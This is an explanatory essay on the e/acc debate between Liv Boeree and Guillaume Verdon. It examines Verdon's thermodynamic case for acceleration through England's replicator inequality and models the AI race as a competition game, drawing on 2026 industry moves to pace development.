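# Liv Boeree and Guillaume Verdon on effective accelerationism: the Win-Win podcast conversation

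## The episode, its host and its guest

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose supporters believe technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who now runs an AI hardware company, co-founded it in 2022 and became its best-known voice under the name Beff Jezos, a play on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player. Her podcast, *Win-Win*, is about ways out of destructive competition, including the race to build AI. Their conversation is part of a wider public argument between people who want to build AI faster and people who fear that haste will end in catastrophe.

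Boeree's podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, had reached episode #55 by 1 April 2026, and its listings up to that date include no episode with Verdon. They would not include a video-only release or one from later in 2026. No show notes or transcript are available either, so the episode's number, title, date, length and running order are unconfirmed, as is what either speaker said. The available sources for their views are their other interviews, debates and writings.

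### What the two sides want

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. The research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and attempts to understand what goes on inside a model. The advocacy ranges from modest requests, such as outside testing of new models, to calls for a halt in training the strongest ones. Few people in the field oppose AI as such. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was behind a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When he came on the podcast in February 2024, Boeree pointed out that the signatories included the heads of two companies building the technology, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

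An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If AI made a dictatorship permanently impossible to overthrow, for example, that would count even if nobody died.

p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe. It is a judgement, and nobody has a way to measure it. Two people's figures are comparable only if both have the same catastrophe and the same period in mind, and only if they agree on whether to assume that someone builds very powerful AI in the first place. Nor does a high figure settle how fast to go. Suppose one person puts p(doom) at 20 per cent but thinks that delay would do nothing to lower it. That person has no reason, on this ground at least, to slow down. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent, and thinks a few years of safety research would halve it, may have a strong one.

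E/acc has a shorter creed, which the notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a recorded debate, summarize as going faster because "progress is the only path forward". Liron Shapira, an opponent who thinks catastrophe is likely and close, gives a fuller version in the notes to Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). He says e/acc's supporters believe that speeding up new technology always has the highest expected value for humanity, meaning the best average outcome, weighted by probability. By his account, they allow no exceptions, though an AI that disempowered humanity would be one. His summary is partisan and somewhat mocking, but it identifies a real dispute over whether AI far more capable than people is one more technology, like electricity, or something for which the record of past technologies is a poor guide.

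The movement took shape in 2022 on Twitter (now X), largely among pseudonymous accounts. The notes to Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* credit two anonymous founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. The word "effective" in the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. "Accelerationism" comes from an older strand of political thought, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, in which capitalism and technology drive each other.

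The investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon for *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, an episode of the podcast *American Optimist*. In the episode notes, Lonsdale presents e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Degrowth is the view that rich economies should stop aiming at growth and use less. "Doomer" is an unfriendly word for someone with a high p(doom). Degrowth campaigners object to growth itself, whereas many people in AI safety strongly want growth and worry about an accident that would end it. An argument that works against degrowth may therefore not answer concerns about AI safety, and Boeree, judging by her podcast, is not a degrowth campaigner.

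### Liv Boeree

Boeree took a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics and then, with student debt to pay off, appeared on a poker game show. She went on to win a European Poker Tour event, worth €1.25 million, and later a World Series of Poker bracelet. She is the only woman to have won both, according to the notes to *Liv Boeree*, an interview for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

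Poker also led Boeree to charity. She co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which encouraged players to give part of their winnings to charities with strong evidence of results. By the time she was a guest on *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (Greenberg, 2023), AI risk had become one of her main concerns. Moloch is her name, taken from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, for competition that pushes everyone into an outcome nobody wants. AI is a leading example in her account. She also discussed it in *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*, an interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful technologies. The interview began with Moloch and beauty filters and reached AI after about half an hour, with a separate chapter on AI acceleration.

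*Win-Win* grew out of the same idea. Boeree says its purpose is to explore humanity's biggest problems through game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its motto is "Don't hate the players, change the game!" She uses "win-win" to mean an outcome or set of rules that leaves everyone involved better off. So *Win-Win* discussions of a harmful race usually focus on which rules would make the competitors behave differently, and much less often on who is to blame.

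Her AI episodes generally lean towards caution. The episode with Hendrycks, which ran for an hour and forty minutes, covered arms races, rogue AI, open source and the risks of centralised power. In March 2024 she and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how to align markets with defensive technology, and the vulnerable world hypothesis (roughly, that some future invention could wreck civilisation unless society changes how it governs itself). In September 2025 Boeree wrote, in her introduction to an episode with Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, that the labs were still a long way from proving that anyone could safely control superintelligent AI.

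Other episodes would appeal to e/acc supporters. In November 2025 Boeree hosted the British politician Katie Lam and complained in her notes of a fear of risk that was "suffocating the British soul". The economist Tyler Cowen, a guest in January 2026, thinks AI is overhyped and that slow human institutions are the real bottleneck. In April 2024 Boeree and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie discussed degrowth, but Boeree asked how to become sustainable while keeping the quality of life people are used to.

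Boeree has also tried to change how such arguments run. Episode #55 was an "anti-debate" on whether governments or markets should control AI, in a format devised by the producer Stephanie Lepp. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, faced Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticized the company. After the usual opening statements and rebuttals, each had to steelman the other (put the opposing case as strongly as possible), then attack his own position, then look for a synthesis. The synthesis stage was the longest, at about 26 of the 86 minutes. Boeree posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers which man they found more compelling, and called the format "still experimental".

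### Guillaume Verdon

Verdon trained in physics and applied mathematics. According to Fridman in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon completed a doctorate in quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers for machine learning, then worked on quantum computing at Google before starting his own company, Extropic. Lonsdale adds that Verdon led the work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, under Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

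Extropic wants to build hardware for generative AI that uses physical processes ordinary chips are designed to suppress. A generative model produces text or images by sampling, which means making many random choices with carefully set odds. A conventional processor has to compute each choice. Extropic is betting that a circuit can instead take the randomness from its own thermal noise, the constant jitter of electrons at any temperature above absolute zero, and do the same work with far less energy. Thermodynamics also links the company to e/acc, because Verdon uses its terms to argue for faster growth.

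For over a year, Verdon kept his work as a physicist separate from the polemics he posted as Beff Jezos. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as the person behind the account. Lex Fridman, who interviewed him later that month, called the article "doxxing", meaning exposing someone's identity without consent, and introduced him as two identities in one mind.

Whether or not Forbes was right to identify Verdon, doing so let listeners know that he has a financial interest in the debate over AI safety. His company, Extropic, stands to gain if demand for AI computing keeps rising, and many proposals for slowing AI down would limit computing power or the training runs that use it. People who heard him debate AI safety earlier in 2023 could not take this interest into account because they did not know who he was. It has no bearing on whether his arguments from physics are sound, but it is a reason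 to be careful with his forecasts and his judgements about regulation, which depend much more on trust.

Boeree's stake is mostly social. She has worked for about a decade alongside effective altruists who fund and promote AI safety. They are among her guests and audience, and deciding that they had got AI wrong could strain those relationships. She has also had one declared financial interest, which points in a different direction. In February 2026 she made an episode about language models playing poker with Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. She told listeners that it was part of a paid partnership, the first on her channel, and that the views in it were her own. One sponsored episode about poker is weak evidence of bias either way, and the sum involved is surely small beside Verdon's interest in the AI hardware company he founded.

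### Verdon's public debates

Verdon has argued his case in public since before he used his own name. These are the main occasions, with two long interviews that set out his views at length:

- 2023, before the Forbes article: Verdon and Bayeslord, both anonymous, debate AI safety with the podcaster Nathan Labenz on Moment of Zen.
- September 2023: Shapira takes on Verdon, Bayeslord and other e/acc supporters in a live audio discussion on X. Doom Debates, the podcast Shapira started the following year, released the recording, almost four hours of it, on 30 December 2025.
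- 29 December 2023: the three-hour interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon* (2023), in the same month as the Forbes article.
- Early 2024: a long debate with Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on entropy, competition and the balance of power in society.
- 25 March 2026: a debate of an hour and 38 minutes with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin's alternative to e/acc, called d/acc, favours speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies first.
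- 2026: an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded for a documentary film called *Machine God*.

Among Verdon's opponents, Shapira and Leahy argued that the course e/acc recommends leads to catastrophe. Buterin shares much of Verdon's enthusiasm for technology but disputes which technologies should come first. Boeree is probably closer to Buterin than to Shapira, because she is interested in markets that reward defensive technology and impatient with overcautious government. But Leahy and Shapira would recognise her worry about races between AI labs.

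In both 2026 recordings the physics comes before any discussion of slowing AI down, which gives some idea of how Verdon builds his case. With Buterin, thermodynamics came up seven minutes in, and a16z crypto marks the core disagreement at 28 minutes and the question of slowing down at 54. With Hsu, the first long chapter runs nearly twenty minutes and is titled "Hyperstition vs AI Doom"; a hyperstition is a belief that helps to make itself true by being spread. A chapter on doomers and the centralisation of power followed at 40 minutes. The physics came next and took 23 minutes, the longest chapter before Verdon's own story, and the debate over a pause came last.

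## Verdon's argument from physics for faster growth

Verdon's case for faster growth starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work: a charged battery has plenty, and a cup of tea at room temperature has almost none. Dissipating free energy means using it up, which leaves waste heat and raises entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to an observer. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

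1. Physics favours systems that capture and dissipate more free energy.
2. Life, markets and AI are such systems.
3. Growth in energy use therefore measures a civilisation's success.
4. So we ought to accelerate.

The argument goes back to e/acc's founding post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022. In it, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. They cited the physicist Jeremy England for dissipation-driven adaptation, the hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. They treated evolution as a special case of this process and intelligence as a faster version of it. They also described companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form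 of intelligence that directs energy towards growth.

Verdon has since stated the last two steps more bluntly. In December 2023 he told Fridman that thermodynamic adaptation got us here, and that e/acc's core thesis is "that process is good and we should keep it going". In July 2026 he told Hsu on Manifold that free energy capture is "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" than pleasure and pain.

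The founding post is rough, as its authors say, but England's work is precise enough to check. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, Verdon recalls writing the post around the time he was founding his company, when he was already thinking about thermodynamics. In 2026 he was still planning a peer-reviewed version with researchers from the lab of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

### England's inequality

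Molecules obey laws that work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Yet bacteria divide all the time, and nobody has seen two turn back into one bacterium and some food. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) worked out the minimum entropy that such one-way behaviour must produce.

He begins with a single microscopic change in a system whose surroundings stay at a constant temperature. Building on a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, he relates the odds of the change to the heat it releases:

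(chance of the change) / (chance of its exact reverse) = e^(βQ)

Here Q is the heat released, and β is 1 divided by the temperature in units of energy. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to run backwards.

Nobody can follow every molecule in a flask, so England groups the microscopic arrangements into two broad states, "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". Averaging over all the routes between them turns the equation into an inequality. Going from one bacterium to two must produce a total entropy of at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of that transition to the chance of going back.

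The last step is to apply this to anything that copies itself. In a short time, the chance that a replicator makes a copy is proportional to its copying rate, and the chance that the new copy reverts is proportional to its decay rate. So:

βΔq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

- Δq is the average heat that making one copy releases into the surroundings, and βΔq is the entropy this heat adds there.
- Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the food as well as the replicator.
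- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- δ is the rate at which a new copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from.

The left-hand side is the total entropy produced per copy, and the right-hand side is its minimum. If a replicator copies itself a thousand times as fast as its copies revert, each copy must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9, units of entropy.

The same inequality caps the growth rate g at δ × e^(βΔq + Δs). If the entropy per copy rises from 5 units to 6, the maximum copying rate rises from about 148 times the decay rate to about 403 times. This is the best support for Verdon in the paper. England concludes that, of two replicators with the same durability and internal entropy change, the one that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

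He applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of about four years, and estimated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The figure in experiments is roughly 10. DNA is far more durable, so the minimum for doubling at the same rate would be 16, more than the reaction can supply. He also calculated that a dividing cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat.

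### Does nature select for maximum dissipation?

England's inequality sets a minimum for how much a replicator must dissipate, which is much weaker than showing a tendency towards the maximum. A replicator can dissipate far more than the minimum and get no extra growth from it. Similarly, a flight from London to New York takes a certain amount of fuel, but the airline that burns the most fuel won't necessarily carry the most passengers.

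A replicator can also grow faster without dissipating more. Suppose g is 10 per hour and δ is 1 per hour, for net growth of 9. Doubling both rates doubles net growth to 18 but leaves the ratio at 10 and the minimum dissipation at about 2.3 units. England makes this point about RNA, whose fragility could be an advantage in the right circumstances. He adds that his version of the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat. Its slowest reactions probably limit its growth instead.

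Then there is the phrase "exponentially more likely", which Verdon used with Fridman for matter that is better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat. There is an exponential in the physics, but it compares a change with its own reverse. Verdon is comparing one possible future with another. For two microscopic outcomes A and B of the same starting point, England's first equation gives:

(chance of A) / (chance of B) = e^(β(Q_A − Q_B)) × (chance of A reverting) / (chance of B reverting)

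Extra heat favours A only if the last factor doesn't cancel the advantage, and it often does. A log in a shed would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can sit there for decades because nothing sets it alight. Thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast a permitted change will happen, or whether it will happen on a timescale people care about. Dissipation-driven adaptation may still describe some driven systems well, but it is a broader hypothesis than the 2013 inequality, so the inequality's certainty doesn't extend to it.

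Even the inequality's meaning is disputed. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), by the mathematical physicist David Ruelle, rederives England's relation by another route and takes its physical basis seriously. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but rejects the usual reading of the result. He objects to treating δ as a constant rate of reversion per replicator, because if existing replicators speed up the making of new ones, they must also speed up the reverse reaction. The problem appears when England's bound is extended to a population of n replicators. The entropy per copy would then have to be at least ln(g/δ) + ln n, and no finite amount satisfies that for every n.

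Real organisms avoid the contradiction because they don't revert to their ingredients. They die and leave waste, which is a separate process with its own thermodynamics. Kolchinsky calculates the bound using the death rate anyway. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates the actual figure at 330 billion. The bound is therefore too low by a factor of more than 40 billion, which makes it useless for working out how fast bacteria grow.

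It would be even less informative about markets or AI. England lets the observer decide what counts as a copy, so a company's branches could in principle be treated as replicators. If branches opened a thousand times as often as they closed, the same shortcut would give a minimum of 6.9 units, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. A light bulb uses far more than that in a billionth of a second. We know from electricity meters that economies and data centres consume enormous amounts of energy, but England's inequality doesn't explain it.

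A more modest version of the first premise is hard to deny. Verdon also told Fridman that systems good at growth and replication are more likely to be around in the future, which is close to Darwin's idea. But the best replicators need not use the most energy. England lists simpler construction and wearing out faster among the ways a replicator can outcompete others.

### Energy use as a measure of success

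The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. Verdon explained its milestones to Fridman: type I uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, type II uses the Sun's whole output, and type III does the same for a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the ranking into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose base-10 logarithm is 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K ≈ 0.73. Level 1 is 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times more. (Sagan's level 1 is easier to reach than Verdon's type I, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or K ≈ 1.12.)

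The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the world's energy use would raise K by only 0.03. Reaching level 1 would require about nine doublings, which would take a little over 300 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or about 210 years at 3 per cent.

Energy use is a useful rough indicator of how well people live. Hospitals, clean water, refrigeration and transport all take power, and people who have very little of it usually live worse. But K is the same whether the power runs hospitals or heats empty buildings, and whether it is shared by eight billion people or by four billion who each use twice as much.

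Efficiency is particularly awkward for Verdon's argument. If Extropic's energy-saving chips succeeded and nothing else changed, humanity would have the same AI and a lower K. He told Hsu on Manifold that he left quantum computing because more efficient AI would do more to move humanity up the scale. That makes sense if people use the saved energy for more computing, or for discoveries that unlock new sources of energy. But then efficiency is good because of what people get out of the energy, and watts are only a proxy for that.

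Verdon states the goal in different ways. One passage of the founding post describes matter converting free energy to entropy, and another has "utility" in place of entropy. In 2026 he talked about how much energy a life form uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts, and said he wanted to maximise the "coherence time of civilization". These goals can conflict, since a civilisation that burned through its resources in a century might use more power at its peak than one that lasted a million years.

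### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were all correct, it would only describe what tends to happen, and Verdon wants a conclusion about what people should do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers move from one to the other without explaining how. That move requires at least one premise about value, which Verdon supplies when he calls the process "good". This is legitimate, but it means his conclusion doesn't have the authority of physics, even though the founding post refers to following the "will of the universe".

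In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader makes the objection by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer. The doctor tells her that her death is the will of the universe and that her nutrients will feed newer living things. Even if the doctor is right about the biology, the patient would still want the treatment.

On Manifold, Verdon argued that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He said that optimising for these signals leads to slot machines, endless short videos and drugs, and proposed aiming instead at persistence itself, which he said physics can measure. He compared this change to the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy.

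This is a reasonable complaint about hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, but it gives weaker support for making energy capture the goal. What a feeling evolved to track is a separate question from why it matters to the person who has it. Sweetness probably evolved as a signal of calories, but people don't value a birthday cake for its calorie count. Hedonism is also not the only alternative to energy capture, since people value freedom, knowledge and each other as well as pleasure. And maximising energy use can go wrong as easily as maximising pleasure, since a planet covered in electric heaters would use a lot of energy and do little good.

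His other defence is the slogan "accelerate or die". Groups that embrace technology will outcompete groups that don't, he says, so anyone who wants a place in the future should join in. This does get from facts to advice, because it starts from something the listener already wants. But it seems at odds with his claim in the same interview that progress is inevitable and nobody can stop it. If that is true, a movement to defend progress has little to do. Verdon answers that people can still choose whether to be left behind and how much needless suffering occurs on the way, but that answer no longer rests on physics.

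Wanting to persist doesn't always favour the highest speed either. Reaching level 1 would take two or three centuries. A civilisation that paused for ten years and then grew at its old rate would get there ten years late, but one that destroyed itself would never get there. Someone could fully accept Verdon's measure and still support a delay if it made collapse even slightly less likely.

### If AI replaced humanity

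Some AI catastrophes would not count as failures on this measure. If AI systems displaced humanity, covered the Earth in solar panels and ran on 10¹⁷ watts, K would be 1.1, compared with 1.0 for a world of thriving humans using 10¹⁶ watts. Judged by energy use, the world without people would be the better one, but it would plainly be a failure by Boeree's win-win standard.

Verdon has faced versions of this case several times. In the founding post, he and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not run on living cells. They also said people need not worry about "zombie" AI, which would be intelligent but have no experiences, because conscious systems would outcompete it. They did not derive this claim, and England's inequality has no term for consciousness.

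When Fridman asked whether AI replacing humans worried him, Verdon said the most likely future included both people who augment themselves with AI and AI that isn't anchored to anything biological. Fridman then raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AI over humans. Verdon replied that customers currently do the selecting, by keeping the AI systems that are useful to them, much as people bred wolves into dogs. It wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

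By 2026 Verdon sounded more relaxed about the outcome. On Manifold, Hsu raised the view that nothing could compensate for humans going away. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution selects for wanting one's genes to continue, but he urged people to look beyond their own side and called for a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. He expected unmodified humans, altered humans, human-machine hybrids and fully synthetic minds all to exist at some point. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said. He also wanted a symbiotic outcome, with neither humans nor AI parasitic on the other.

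The forecasts about coexistence may be right, but they don't save the third premise, because they are only reasons to think the hard case won't arise. The question was what to say if it did. Verdon can answer that question by appealing to a wider morality, which lets him accept replacement consistently. But he can then no longer assume that what is good for growth is good for the people he is trying to persuade.

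The remaining replies add a separate value. A commenter on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* reports Verdon as saying that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Verdon talked to Fridman about a responsibility to future humans, and to Hsu about saving lives and avoiding unnecessary suffering, although he also told Hsu that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. Many people in AI safety would share these values. But anyone who holds them must rank a thriving human world at K = 1.0 above an unconscious machine world at 1.1, and so must give up energy use as the measure of success. Growth then matters for its effect on conscious beings, and the right speed depends on how likely moving fast is to harm them.

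## Whether competition corrects itself or traps everyone

Knowing the right speed for AI development helps little if nobody can choose it. A company that wants to slow down may not dare to while its rivals continue. Boeree sees this kind of competition as a trap, while Verdon expects competition to be a large part of what makes AI safe.

### What makes competition a trap

One of Boeree's examples comes from Instagram. While building a following there, she noticed that her photos got more likes when she used a beauty filter, which subtly alters a person's features. But once she had seen the filtered version of a photo she used to love, she no longer liked the original, she said in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. Her followers were comparing themselves with an artificial picture. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel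 terrible too, but there were too many influencers for them all to agree to stop. An influencer who merely suspects that her rivals use filters has a reason to use them herself.

Boeree calls this a Moloch trap. Following Scott Alexander, she describes Moloch as the god of "multipolar traps", in which each person has an incentive to do something that leaves the whole group worse off. In game theory, the result is a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone even though everyone could benefit from changing together. People can fall into one without being foolish or misinformed. If the front rows at a stadium concert stand up to see better, the people behind them have to stand too, and everyone ends up with tired legs and no better view. The noise keeps them from agreeing to sit down again. Boeree doesn't think Moloch is a real agent, but she personifies these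 forces because people remember stories.

Boeree considers competition neutral in itself and says the incentives within it determine how it turns out. She considers the Olympics healthy competition because they entertain the world and bring it together. She prefers the words "healthy" and "unhealthy" to "positive-sum" and "negative-sum", which she admits she uses more loosely than game theorists do.

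Whether competition is harmful depends largely on whose interests count. Two bakeries in a price war are trapped, since both would earn more if neither cut prices. But their customers get cheaper bread, and few people would want to rescue the bakers. In another of Boeree's examples, fish farmers share a lake. Each can save money by quietly switching off an expensive filter, but if they all do it, the pollution kills fish and they all earn less, with no benefit to anyone else. If the AI race is like the price war, the public gains from the strain on the companies, but if it is like the lake, both lose.

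### The AI race as each of them sees it

Boeree told Hear This Idea that a strong race gives AI companies an incentive to go as fast as possible, often at the expense of safety. She also worries about the companies that buy AI. She argued that markets can only account for values that somebody has priced, so a company that maximises profit may damage unpriced things such as mental health, and AI would make such companies more efficient at what they already do. Her extreme example is a meth dealer who uses a powerful AI to sell as much meth as possible. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't help, because the AI could do this while obeying the dealer perfectly.

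Verdon puts more trust in buyers, whose role he compared to that of dog breeders when he spoke to Fridman. On this view, a company whose model ignores instructions or invents facts will lose business to one with a better model, so markets reward AI that serves its users, and laboratories don't have to make pacts with their rivals.

This fits e/acc's wider idea of techno-capital, that markets and technology form one self-improving system. Profits pay for better technology, which earns more profits, and competition eliminates what doesn't work. If that is right, slowing the system from outside also slows the process that finds and fixes its mistakes.

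Verdon is surely right about some failures. A coding assistant that deleted its users' files would soon lose those users, and its maker would have a strong reason to fix it.

Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is close to Boeree's description of a trap. If groups that embrace technology outcompete the rest, a group that wanted to slow down couldn't safely do it alone. Boeree says the same about AI companies. They disagree about where the race leads and whether customers can steer it.

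### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows what must be true for Verdon's argument to hold. Two companies each decide whether to build AI carefully or to rush. The last column subtracts 2 from the payoff of any company that rushes, because customers punish unreliable products.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Company's payoff | Payoff with customer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
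| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Rush | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Careful | Rush | 1 | 1 |
| Rush | Rush | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival rushes. Boeree's trap is that both companies therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

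With the penalty, a company does better by being careful. It gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival rushes. Both companies are therefore careful without a treaty or a regulator, as in the market Verdon describes.

The penalty has to be greater than 1, because rushing gains a company exactly 1 whatever its rival does. A smaller penalty is worse than none. If customers took away only 0.5, both companies would still rush, and each would end up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get without a penalty.

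The size of the prize also matters. Suppose rushing alone were worth 10 rather than 4, because the first company to build a very powerful system would dominate the market. With a penalty of 2, a company would still get 8 for rushing past a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful. Customers would have to impose a penalty of more than 7 to make being careful the better choice. So if companies expect the race to be more decisive, Verdon can rely less on ordinary commercial pressure to keep them careful.

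Companies might also restrain each other, because they release model after model. Under the original payoffs, with no customer penalty, each company could stay careful until the other rushes, then rush in every later round. A company that rushes first would gain 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in each round after that (2 instead of 3). Staying careful is therefore worthwhile if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before. But companies must be able to see what their rivals are doing and expect the game to continue. If a company thinks the next model will settle the contest, the threat of losses in later rounds won't deter it from rushing.

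### When customers don't punish haste

Customers mainly punish harm that they suffer themselves, so someone who uses a model to write convincing scam emails may be very satisfied with it. Suppose customers bear half the damage from a rushed product and the penalty shrinks in proportion, from 2 to 1. A company then has no advantage in being careful, and if customers bear less than half, it does better by rushing.

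The law can provide some of the correction that competition lacks. The host of Hear This Idea pointed out that he could sue McDonald's if a meal gave him food poisoning, but it was unclear whom to sue if an AI model that one company leased to another caused harm. Boeree said regulation had somewhat restrained casinos and polluters, and she wanted some for AI too.

Delay also weakens the penalty. If a company discounts future losses at 15 per cent a year, a penalty of 2 that arrives in five years counts as slightly less than 1 today, so the company rushes. Boeree's example of short-sighted markets is oil, which she thinks is far too cheap for something so scarce. Oil isn't the best example, because an owner who expects a shortage can make money by keeping it in the ground, which raises today's price. Nobody has a similar reason to hold back an AI system whose faults will appear only after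 its maker has moved on to the next one.

People also choose products they later regret. On Boeree's podcast in October 2025, Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, argued that companies engineer smartphones like slot machines and that markets create desires instead of meeting needs. Verdon seems to partly agree, since he complained to Hsu on Manifold about slot machines and endless short videos. But customers chose those products. Dog buyers similarly liked flat faces, and breeders gave them pugs that struggle to breathe. Markets may well reward AI that people keep using, which isn't always AI that does them good.

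Irreversible harm is the hardest case for Verdon. Markets correct mistakes by trial and error. A product fails, customers leave, and its maker or a competitor does better next time. This works badly if the first failure leaves no chance to try again. A company also can't lose more than everything it has. If it is worth 10 units, the threat of bankruptcy deters it equally whether its product would do 10 units of damage or 10 million.

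Perhaps investors would see such a disaster coming, even if customers didn't. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who discuss AI risk give too little attention to market signals, according to Boeree's notes to his January 2026 episode. Share prices combine the judgements of many people with money at stake. Boeree, a former poker player, likes that sort of discipline and told Hear This Idea that betting is "a tax on nonsense". But nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. An investor who expected catastrophe could still borrow heavily and spend the money now, so prices may carry some information about the risk, but they are a much better guide to next year's profits.

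Hear This Idea's host raised a good objection to this pessimism, asking Boeree why companies haven't already ruined everything after centuries of chasing profit. She said she felt conflicted. She enjoys the gadgets, but she suspects that we are borrowing from the future and that things would be worse without regulation.

Another answer is that companies are hard to copy and become less efficient as they grow. The episode's notes quote the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that natural selection among companies is weak because a well-run company can't reliably copy itself. They also quote a news report on the researchers Bettencourt and West, who studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow. AI systems may not have these limits. Anyone with the files can copy a model exactly. Boeree also expects that adding more AI agents could raise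 output more than proportionally, though she says she is no expert on how companies work.

Faster selection would help Verdon's case if customers chose models for the right reasons, because a reliable model could replace a bad one within days. But a model that was good at holding people's attention or hiding its mistakes could spread just as quickly.

### What AI companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. One would expect such a request in a Moloch trap. Like the influencers who hated beauty filters, the signatories wanted a kind of restraint that no single competitor could provide.

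But the letter is evidence about what employees want, and those who chose to sign it may not share the views of their colleagues, let alone those of the executives and investors who set a company's pace. Signing a letter is also much easier than giving up a lead. If the executives would rather race than have everyone slow down, their companies are getting what they want rather than being trapped, and the case for slowing them has to rest on harm to other people.

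Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did give up time in developing its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

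In the simple game, a company that is careful while its rival rushes gets the worst payoff. Anthropic's decision therefore counts against any claim that competition leaves companies no room for caution, but it doesn't show how much room they have. Six weeks is a short time, smaller-scale research continued at the company, and a firm that can survive a six-week delay might not survive a two-year one. The decision doesn't support Verdon's side much either, unless customers turn out to reward Anthropic for the extra care.

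In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. The future being modelled is very uncertain, so the figure is best read as meaning that the delay would hardly postpone these capabilities at all.

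If the estimate is about right, one company's restraint gives the world very little extra time, as Boeree would expect. That doesn't prove there is a trap, because postponing one stage of one company's work might have a small effect even if no rival took advantage of it. Better evidence would be rivals speeding up in response, or Anthropic cutting the delay short because nobody had joined in. Six weeks of security work could also make the next model safer without delaying it much.

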